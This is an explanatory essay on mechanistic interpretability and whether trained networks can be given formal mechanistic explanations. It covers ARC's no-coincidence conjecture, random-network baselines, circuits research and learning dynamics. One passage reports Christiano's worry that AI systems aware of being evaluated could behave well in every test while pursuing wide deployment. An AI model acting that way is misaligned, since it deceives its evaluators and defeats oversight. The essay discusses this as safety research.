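# Can neural networks be explained by a formal theory of their mechanisms?

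## Networks, mechanisms and formal theories

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, through small corrections that bring the function's outputs closer to examples of the desired output. Large language models are neural networks, and the biggest have trillions of weights. Their developers can read every weight and follow every step of the arithmetic, but they usually cannot tell why it produces a correct translation or a valid proof. The field of mechanistic interpretability seeks mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of a trained network's behaviour that researchers derive from its weights and internal steps rather than infer from examples of its outputs. Researchers still disagree about whether such explanations can be as exact as a mathematical theory, for small networks as well as large ones.

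### A network with two neurons

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

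Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a small network that computes "exclusive or". Its output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot do this. Two neurons feeding an output can. Without a final ReLU, which makes no difference to the four cases below, the network is:

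h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network adds its inputs and subtracts twice any amount by which the sum exceeds 1. Jurafsky and Martin set these weights by hand, but in practice gradient descent finds them. It repeatedly moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

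Suppose the two neurons are already right but the output weights are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and −2. The output for (1, 1) is then 1 where it should be 0, and the other three outputs are correct. If the loss is the average squared error over the four cases, it is 0.25. Its slope is 1 for the first output weight and 0.5 for the second, so a step with learning rate 0.1 changes them to 0.9 and −1.05. The loss drops to about 0.146. Two outputs that were right are now slightly off, at 0.9, but the wrong one has improved by more. Further steps bring the weights towards 1 and −2. Real training adjusts all the weights together, starting from small random values, and usually uses only a few examples per step.

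Nothing in this procedure refers to sums or to an excess over 1. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, without recording why it works. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), an introductory text, ends its description of training with the remark that "by some means the hidden layers are able to detect patterns". Mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to explain how they do this.

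The discussion below refers to three network designs. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. The network above is a tiny MLP. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, combining new input with its activations from the previous step. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, alternates MLPs with attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

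### Testing a network and deriving what it does

The table above records a test of the network on four inputs. The test is complete if x₁ and x₂ are always 0 or 1, but it doesn't show the output at other points, such as (0.5, 0.5). The weights determine the output for every input. Both neurons give x₁ and x₂ equal weight, so the output depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. The output is 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. It is therefore 1 at (0.5, 0.5) and −1 at (3, 0), which is far from the tested inputs.

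The same reasoning gives the network's average output. If both inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, the sums below 1 contribute 1/3 to the average and the sums above 1 contribute another 1/3, so the average is exactly 2/3. The alternative is to estimate the average by sampling, running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. With a hundred random pairs, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.02, and halving that error takes four times as many runs.

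The gap between the two methods is wider for rare behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on formal mechanistic explanations of neural networks, illustrates this in *Competing with sampling* (2025) with a hypothetical detector that flags a network's output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent, so the probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, while someone who knows the structure needs about three million, enough to measure each condition separately. ARC acknowledges that trained networks will rarely be this simple.

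A second example from the Alignment Research Center shows that strict deduction also has a drawback. A network takes n binary digits as input, and a rough calculation from its weights suggests that its average output is 0. When tested on a hundred inputs, however, it outputs 1 every time, so sampling puts the average at 1. The centre holds that a purely deductive estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for twenty digits, because the hundred known outputs count towards the average but nothing in the calculation connects them with the rest. Almost anyone would trust the sampling estimate here. The centre replies that if the network really does output 1 everywhere, some short explanation of that fact exists, and the deductive method may answer 1 only once it has found that explanation. The case for strict deduction depends heavily on whether this reply is true.

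Networks of realistic size cannot be tested on every input, since even a hundred binary digits allow about 10³⁰ different inputs. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, points out that programmers face the same difficulty when they reverse engineer an unfamiliar program, and that they overcome it because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does. Simon and colleagues observe that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity.

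A network's weights do not by themselves explain it. They let us compute the output for any single input by running the network, but we lack a way to reach conclusions about many inputs without going through them one by one. Paul Christiano (2026) gives a current example in *Returning to ARC*. We can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves maths problems generated from a simple distribution, but nobody can calculate that success rate from the weights.

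The practical worry is that a network may behave well on every test and badly elsewhere. Christiano argues that because nobody knows why a large network works, nobody knows which change in its inputs would make it stop working. Tests are weakest when a network's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. Christiano holds that AI systems are already aware of being evaluated, so a system that aimed only to be deployed as widely as possible would look well behaved in every evaluation. More tests of the same kind would not expose it, but an explanation of why the system gives true answers in training might, if that explanation included the system's belief that it is in training. Christiano directs the Alignment Research Center and was recruiting for it when he wrote this, but his point about tests does not depend on his optimism about the centre's methods.

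### What a formal theory would need

An account of neural networks would count as a formal theory if it had an exact definition of explanation, a measure of how good an explanation is, and a method for finding explanations, and if it succeeded on test cases where researchers can check the answer by other means.

Simon and colleagues note that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that it also lacks a general logic for getting from experimental results to formal claims about mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose defining the field's product as explanations that are "model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic, and falsifiable". Such explanations concern the model itself,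 refer to things really present in it, trace causes step by step and could be proved false.

Such a definition has to distinguish matching a network's outputs from matching its internal steps. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) call the first behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate values to stay close to the network's activations at each layer. For the two-neuron network, the explanation "It takes the difference between the inputs and drops the sign" fits all four rows of the table. But it misdescribes the mechanism, and it gives the wrong output at (0.5, 0.5), where the difference is 0 and the network's output is 1.

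Experiments on the inside of a network can mislead too. Switching off h₂ changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. This proves that h₂ matters, but not whether it checks that both inputs are 1 or measures how far their sum exceeds 1. The two accounts differ when the inputs are fractions. Hu and colleagues describe this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role, and illustrate it with a neuroscience example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so it was poor evidence of what the silenced region does.

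Even an exact definition would not be enough if it only sorted accounts into explanations and non-explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this complaint about one well-known formal definition, a causal match between a network and a simpler algorithm: it is binary, while explanations vary in quality and completeness. A loose definition also lets in empty answers. As Gauderis and colleagues remark, describing every part of a network as "a mathematical function" is valid and trivial. Their remedy borrows from data compression. The cost of describing a network's behaviour D by way of an explanation E is

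L(D) = L(E) + L(D | E),

where L(E) is the length of the explanation in bits and L(D | E) is the length of the corrections needed to recover the true behaviour from it. They then set a limit on the error and prefer the simplest explanation that stays within it. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* contains a related score. The difficulty, which Gauderis and colleagues concede, is that the length of an explanation depends on the language and on what the reader already knows. "The output rises with the sum and then falls" is a shorter account of the two-neuron network than its formulas are, and a vaguer one. How many bits the extra precision is worth is a choice somebody has to make.

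Even with a sound definition and a sound measure, we might be unable to find the explanations. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network by training. For two neurons, the search consists of reading a few numbers, but for a trillion weights it would have to be a large automated computation.

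Two of the standards that Simon and colleagues set for a theory of deep learning also apply directly to a formal theory of mechanisms. It should make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and it should be explicit about where it stops applying. But they expect a different kind of theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe the training process and coarse statistics of trained networks, somewhat as physics describes a gas without following each molecule. They grant that such a theory would be too low-level to settle, on its own, what a network's parts mean. Even if it succeeded completely, it could leave open why a particular network gives a particular answer.

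### Understanding for people and for algorithms

Researchers who talk about "understanding" a network may have any of three aims, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

Most work in the field aims to give people a partial understanding of a network. A typical result picks out a few components and shows what they do together. Hu and colleagues cite, for example, a group of attention heads in a language model that identifies the indirect object of a clause. Such a finding can be correct and useful even if nearly everything else in the model remains unexplained.

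Complete reverse engineering is a much larger task. Olah compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. Just as a programmer must work out which stretches of memory hold which variables, the researcher must divide the activations into parts that can be understood separately, and single neurons are often the wrong parts. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated computer program, but the result would be something a person could read.

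The Alignment Research Center expects the structure of trained networks to be far too complicated for people to understand fully, so it wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can take as input and use to estimate how the network behaves. Such an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. The centre contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the "partial, human understanding" that almost all other interpretability research seeks.

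An explanation as long as the network's weights can still be useful, because it can make an estimate feasible when the weights alone would not. In the example of the three rare conditions, an estimator with only the weights would need 10¹⁸ runs. An explanation showing that the conditions are independent makes the same estimate feasible, even if it is a billion numbers long and no person could follow it.

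Whether a billion-number note explains anything depends on what the explanation is for. Simon and colleagues want a theory to be intuitive and to favour simple insight over technical complexity. The note does neither, and nobody would learn from it how the network does arithmetic or why it lies. However, an explanation used to estimate how often a network will fail does not need to be readable, and a readable one that cannot produce the estimate is less useful for that purpose. The formal requirements do matter more when nobody can read the explanation, because people can often tell by reading that an explanation is empty or irrelevant. Without that check, only the definition and the measure of quality can distinguish an explanation from a long string of numbers that happens to produce the right answer.

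## Whether every surprising behaviour has a reason

A definition of explanation is of little use if there are no explanations to find. When the Alignment Research Center defended strict deduction, it assumed that if a network outputs 1 on every input, there must be a short explanation of why. The idea comes from mathematics, where many people believe something similar about numbers.

### Coincidences in mathematics

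Mathematicians are often confident of statements that nobody has proved. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) attributes much of this confidence to what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

Nearly everyone believes that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the digits of π in the long run, but nobody can even rule out that every digit after some point is 0 or 1. Gowers argues that a bias would need a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. By 2023, computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits, which showed no sign of bias.

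Sometimes a surprising coincidence turns out to have a reason. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a million-millionth of a whole number. This is surprising because numbers built in this way from π, e and square roots can usually fall anywhere between two whole numbers. Number theory gives a series for e^(π√163) that begins with the whole number 640320³ + 744 and continues with very small terms, which is why the number is so close to an integer but not equal to one.

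Not every surprising fact needs a reason. Six 9s in a row appear in π before the 800th digit, which Gowers finds surprising, but not enough to need explaining. The principle also doesn't apply to facts that chance would predict. For example, Freeman Dyson told the website Edge he thought it was true but unprovable that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. The digits of large powers of two look random, so a match would be a coincidence and the lack of one needs no special reason.

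A reason in this sense can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until there is evidence that they aren't. In 2023, for example, Gowers gave the unproven Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true, partly because a counterexample would require a strange bias in the prime numbers that nobody could explain.

Gowers gives no justification for the principle and calls its success mysterious. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, describes it as an unprovable belief that most of his colleagues take for granted. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that, given what complexity theory has established about proofs, we should not expect mathematics to be as orderly as Gowers describes. So the principle rests on experience, and how far to trust it depends on whose experience that is and what they were studying.

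### From mathematics to trained networks

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano makes the broader claim that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He imagines simulating billiard balls on a table, running a search algorithm on random logic puzzles, or counting how often random numbers are prime. Someone who predicts the result from the rules will often be wrong at first. For example, the balls might gather on one side of the table, or the search might succeed 99% of the time instead of the expected 1%. Christiano writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the process well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment. He thinks trained networks are the same kind of thing, but far more complex.

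This goes further than Gowers's principle, which he restricts to natural statements, roughly those that one can state without arbitrary constants. A trained network consists almost entirely of such constants. The centre also needs the explanations to be reasonably short. David Matolcsi, who worked at the centre until January 2025, writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that its working belief is that the explanation of a surprising mathematical statement, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement. He calls this belief the cornerstone of the centre's agenda, and finds it plausible for famous theorems but dubious in general.

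The record Christiano appeals to may also be a biased sample, because mathematicians and physicists tend to study things that look as if they will make sense. A critic commenting on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the post in which the centre published its formal version of the idea, argues that most true statements are arbitrary and have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and its true". His example is a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates a row of cells by a fixed rule. If an arbitrary one runs for 15,000 steps without stopping, there may be no further explanation. On this view, the principle works for π because π is the kind of object mathematicians like to study.

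The centre's researchers reply that they can decide which statements need a reason by counting bits instead of relying on taste. Ten bits pick out one of about a thousand possibilities. If each had a 1% chance of coming true, about ten would do so by luck, and nobody should expect reasons for them. A statement that takes n bits to specify calls for a reason only if its chance of being true was much less than 2⁻ⁿ. An automaton that keeps running doesn't meet this standard. Counting bits doesn't answer the critic's further objection that any fixed system of heuristic arguments will have blind spots of the kind Gödel found in systems of proof. The historical record also remains incomplete, because nobody has kept a list of the coincidences that mathematicians noticed, failed to explain and forgot.

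Counting bits also limits what the principle implies about trained networks. Low loss would be an outrageous coincidence in a network with random weights, but gradient descent picked the weights because they give low loss, and choosing a trillion weights can involve trillions of bits of selection. Suppose a network has memorised a table of random answers. Its success on that table is astronomically unlikely by chance, yet the only reason for it is that the weights store the table. Christiano accepts this in a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, where he says that a randomly chosen function has no shorter explanation than its list of values. So the principle could hold for trained networks even if the explanations were as long as the networks themselves. The centre is content with explanations of that length, but the argument gives no reason to expect short ones.

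Some reasons for a network's behaviour lie outside the network. Matolcsi asks why GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The weights encode the association between the words, but its cause is an event in American politics. He worries that once the centre accepts brute facts like this one, it could also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact. Christiano replies that the centre used to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as brute facts too, but no longer does. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained regularities only where they come from data whose source is unknown. That makes the claim easier to refute. If the centre cannot explain a network that plays chess against a known opponent, it cannot attribute the failure to unexplained facts about the outside world.

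### The conjecture about circuits

The Alignment Research Center formulated a conjecture in 2023 to make the belief precise enough to be disproved. Eric Neyman set it out in the centre's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture concerns circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates that turn one string of bits into another. A circuit is reversible if every gate is one-to-one, so that different inputs always give different outputs.

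Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a checking algorithm V, running in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size), that receives the circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with the property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
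- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The advice represents the reason a circuit has the property. Every circuit with the property must have advice that the checker accepts, and almost all random circuits must have none.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely the property is. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. We should therefore expect about 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ such cases, and the chance of finding none is

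(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20 there are about a trillion inputs to consider and about a million expected cases, so the chance of none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰. Neyman suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ circuits of that form, so not even one of them should have the property by chance. Yet some circuits do have it, such as one that flips every bit, where the structure makes the reason obvious because n final zeros become n final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a structural reason for it, however well hidden.

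The centre chose this odd property after two other attempts failed. It began with circuits that have a single output bit and asked for reasons why a circuit always outputs 1. A checker could pass that test without advice by running the circuit on a few inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also compute a constant, so it is no coincidence when one of them always outputs 1. The centre then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because a counterexample may be too rare to find, but the problem with random circuits remained. Reversible circuits seem to avoid that problem because they scramble their inputs well.

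### Why 99% and not 100%

The conjecture resembles the question in complexity theory of whether NP equals coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a short certificate can confirm every "yes", and coNP is the class in which a short certificate can confirm every "no". Most theorists believe the two classes differ. One input that violates the property P is enough to prove that a circuit lacks it, but proving that a circuit has the property may require ruling out all 2²ⁿ inputs.

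A checker that had to reject every circuit without the property P, instead of 99% of random ones, would exist if and only if NP and coNP were equal. Such a checker would accept a circuit, given suitable advice, exactly when P holds, so the advice would be a short certificate that no bad input exists. Given any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves its input unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. (The post's footnote has this the wrong way round.) Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is one of the hardest problems in NP, so short certificates that a circuit never outputs 1 would make NP and coNP equal.

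The 99% condition makes the checker's job far easier, because it allows mistakes on unusual circuits. For example, some circuits leave their first n bits untouched and thoroughly scramble the rest. Such a circuit is expected to have only one bad case instead of 2ⁿ, so the property holds with a chance of about 1/e, or 37%. The checker can accept every circuit of this kind because its first n bits are untouched. It will be wrong about most of them, but they are a tiny fraction of all circuits. The centre's researchers believe that NP and coNP differ but that their conjecture is still true. They also report that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

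The evidence so far is thin. The centre proved a similar statement about graphs with unusually many triangles, but judged that setting too simple to be interesting. Its researchers also randomly generated small reversible circuits with the property, and in each case the reason was plain from looking at the circuit. This experiment avoids the problem of biased memory, because nobody chose the circuits for their beauty. But small circuits have few gates that could obscure a reason, so the result is weak evidence about large ones. De Bona shows in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture more important, but not more likely to be true.

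No proof or refutation seems to have appeared by December 2026. Neyman expects that if the conjecture is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since they probably cannot rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. A refutation would matter more to the Alignment Research Center, which says it might then lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. A proof would not show how to find the advice, and a checker might even satisfy the conjecture with advice that nobody would call a reason.

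### Random networks as a baseline

Whether a behaviour is a coincidence depends on what an unstructured system would do. For networks, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, ask when an MLP with random weights behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They scale the weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink on average, and follow the correlation k between the network's responses to two inputs. In a very wide network, each layer changes k to

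c(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / (a₀² + a₁² + 2a₂² + 6a₃² + …),

where the coefficients depend on the nonlinear function and a₀ is its average value when the input follows a standard bell curve.

ReLU is never negative, so its average a₀ is positive, about 0.4. Two inputs with correlation 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1 with more layers. A deep random ReLU network therefore responds to almost all inputs in nearly the same way. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes a₀ zero. A correlation of 0 then stays at 0, and a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. Dunbar and Aaronson prove, using an approximation for wide networks, that correlations fall towards 0 exactly when the function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions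 without adjustment. It would therefore be astonishing for a deep random tanh network to give the same answer to a thousand unrelated inputs, but ordinary for a deep random ReLU network.

They then propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, without taking a position on whether it is true. The property meant to be rare is that no input made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. As printed, this version is flawed because the property isn't rare enough. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so we should expect only one to do so. If the outputs behave as if random, about 37% of networks have the property by chance, and no checker can accept all of those while rejecting 99% of networks. If the property were instead that no such input makes the first n/2 outputs all negative, the expected number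 of inputs that do would rise to 2^(n/2), and the property would be rare again.

Proving that it is rare would take a stronger theorem. In random reversible circuits of polynomial size, the dependence between outputs is exponentially small. Dunbar and Aaronson prove only a polynomially small dependence for networks, and they think an exponentially small one may require exponentially wide networks.

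## Why the reasons might be simple mechanisms

Even if a network's behaviour has a reason, that reason could be a billion small effects that add up to the right answer but make no sense separately. The no-coincidence principle doesn't rule this out, but most researchers in mechanistic interpretability expect to find simple parts. Their arguments range from an analogy with computer programs to a theory of what training learns first. The best-studied difficulty for these arguments is how language models do arithmetic.

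### The analogy with compiled programs

Olah compares a neural network to a compiled program, which suggests that size alone need not prevent us from understanding a network. A compiled operating system is enormous, yet reverse engineers can often work out what such programs do once they have divided the memory into variables. Readers cannot interpret an instruction such as y = x + 5 until they know what x and y stand for, and Olah regards finding a network's equivalent of variables as the central task.

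Olah says a program's memory usually divides neatly because programmers find tidy layouts easier to think about and because processors handle whole bytes more efficiently than scattered bits. In a network, the nonlinear function plays a role like the processor's. It acts on each neuron separately, which favours storing one feature per neuron. Suppose a layer has to pass on two positive quantities, p and q. If one neuron carries p and another carries q, ReLU leaves both intact. If the neurons carry p + q and p − q instead, ReLU turns the second into zero whenever q is larger than p, and later layers can no longer recover p and q.

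The analogy's weak point is that neural networks have no counterpart to the programmer. People write programs in pieces small enough to keep in their heads, but gradient descent has no such constraint. A network might be more like machine code that somebody adjusted number by number until it worked, and few reverse engineers have experience with programs like that. Olah also concedes that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

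### Parts that researchers have found

Finding simple parts in a real network is better evidence than an analogy. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three claims, which it describes as speculative: networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in activation space; weights connect these features into circuits people can understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

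Their best example is a family of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Each neuron responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's activation gradually fell while activation rose in the neuron for the next orientation. The weights show how the neurons detect curves. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one, and the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. Later neurons use the result to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the mechanism, and the copy behaved much like the original. This test is the most convincing evidence, because a wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have produced a working copy.

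Curve detectors are also an easy case, since anyone might have guessed that an image network would contain them. Olah and colleagues found less obvious features, such as neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. But they also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Even the curve detectors have many small weights whose role the researchers did not know. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they still said they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model.

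They compare their claims to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Their own third claim, that similar mechanisms recur across networks, has had mixed results. They found curve detectors in every serious vision model they examined, and Simon and colleagues collect later evidence in its favour. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models improve. However, the degree of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and networks can learn different algorithms even for modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Even if the same mechanisms did recur, they might not be simple, because the data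 could force every network to learn the same complicated ones.

### An assumption that the field needs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that if a network does well on inputs it has never seen, it must have picked up some structure in its training data. They say data has structure when a short description can reproduce many observations. A network that generalises should therefore contain something like a compact explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract.

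A compact description may not be understandable, as they point out with the example of a zip file. A network might rely on what they call alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but which no person could understand, whatever the translation or effort. To exclude this possibility, they formulate the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence. The weak version requires this only of most important behaviour. An intelligence is "suitable" if it falls within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define.

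Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak version of the principle is true, but they acknowledge that they offer no arguments for it. The field's need for the principle is not evidence that it is true, and nobody can test it until someone defines the complexity class. They also accept that some networks may have memorised answers or may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". The principle matters less to the Alignment Research Center, which could tolerate alien concepts as long as its estimates were accurate.

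### What training learns first

The arguments so far concern trained networks, but training itself might also favor simplicity. If gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, that would be a reason to expect simple mechanisms even where nobody has looked. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out what gradient descent learns in the simplest network with more than one layer, which multiplies its input by two matrices with no nonlinear function between them.

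Such a network learns patterns, each of which links a direction in the inputs to a direction in the outputs. In data about animals, for example, having feathers might go with laying eggs and having a beak. The strength s of a pattern measures how strongly its two sides vary together in the data. Take one pattern, and let the first layer carry it with weight w₁ and the second with weight w₂. The network's version of the pattern then has strength a = w₁w₂, and training should bring a up to s. The squared error is ½(s − w₁w₂)², and for very small steps gradient descent gives

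τ·dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

τ·dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The product rule of calculus combines the two equations:

τ·da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a).

The difference w₁² − w₂² never changes during training, so weights that start equal stay equal. Then w₁² and w₂² both equal a, and

τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a).

At first a is close to zero, so growth is slow. It speeds up as a increases, then slows again as a approaches s, which gives an S-shaped curve. If a starts at a small value a₀, it reaches half its final strength after a time of

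(τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1) ≈ (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀).

The wait depends only weakly on the starting value but is almost inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. For a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned after 1.04τ and a pattern of strength 1 after 3.45τ. The table gives the share of each pattern the network has learned at different times.

| Time | Pattern of strength 4 | Pattern of strength 1 |
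|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 43% | 1% |
| 1.5τ | 98% | 2% |
| 2τ | 100% | 5% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% |

Between about 1.5τ and 2τ, a single pattern describes nearly everything the network has learned. This ordering arises because the network has two layers. With one layer, the equation would be τ·da/dt = s − a, and from a start near zero every pattern would be half learned at about 0.69τ, whatever its strength. In the two-layer network, each weight's correction is multiplied by the other weight, so learning is slow while both weights are small, and a strong pattern gets through this slow phase sooner. Saxe and colleagues note that a network with fewer hidden neurons than patterns learns only the strongest patterns, as many as it has hidden neurons.

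The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that each pattern starts in its own direction in the hidden layer, so that patterns do not compete. Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with networks that started from small random weights, where patterns do compete. They trained the networks on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks and for one with the nonlinear function tanh, though they warned that the match for tanh probably depends on the problem.

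A linear network is easy to explain. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that adding layers changes how such a network learns, but it can still represent only linear maps. It therefore cannot learn "exclusive or", for which the best linear answer is 0.5 in all four cases. The patterns are also simple only in a statistical sense. Each can lie along any direction in the hidden layer, spread over all the neurons, and a strong correlation may not make sense to a person.

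### Beyond linear networks

Learning mechanics, as Simon and colleagues call it, is an attempt to extend such results to realistic networks. They report that nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones. In many of the simplified settings that theorists have solved, the bias towards a few strong patterns increases with smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier training steps or a penalty on large weights.

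They also identify a condition under which training may not build simple parts. They trained a network with 200 ReLU neurons to imitate one with only three. When they multiplied the large network's output by 0.1, its weights had to grow a great deal during training, and they clustered around the small network's three directions so clearly that anyone could read them off. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but through tiny changes to the 200 neurons that left the weights close to their random starting values. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy.

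Because both networks learned, this experiment weakens any argument that infers simple mechanisms from good performance alone. Most tasks require a network to learn new features, so developers generally want rich training. This favourable case is therefore probably common in the first training of a large model. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the later fine-tuning of language models is close to lazy. If so, changes from fine-tuning might be harder to trace to particular components than what the model learned before.

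The theory does not yet explain real networks in general. Theorists can solve networks that are linear in their inputs, such as the two-layer network above, and networks that behave as if linear in their weights, as in lazy training. They can also solve some special cases that are linear in neither, but have no common framework for these. Many researchers believe that training favours simple functions, but they disagree on whether "simple" should mean a short program, a small circuit or small weights. These definitions could differ greatly, since a network with small weights might still take a very long program to describe.

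Simon and colleagues hope the theory will eventually show when the working assumptions of interpretability hold, such as that each feature is a direction and that only a small share of features matter for any one input. These are still assumptions, and "feature" has no formal definition. The researchers expect a theory of large language models to be a "heavy lift" and hope in the near term for explanations of the basic building blocks.

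### Arithmetic by partial rules

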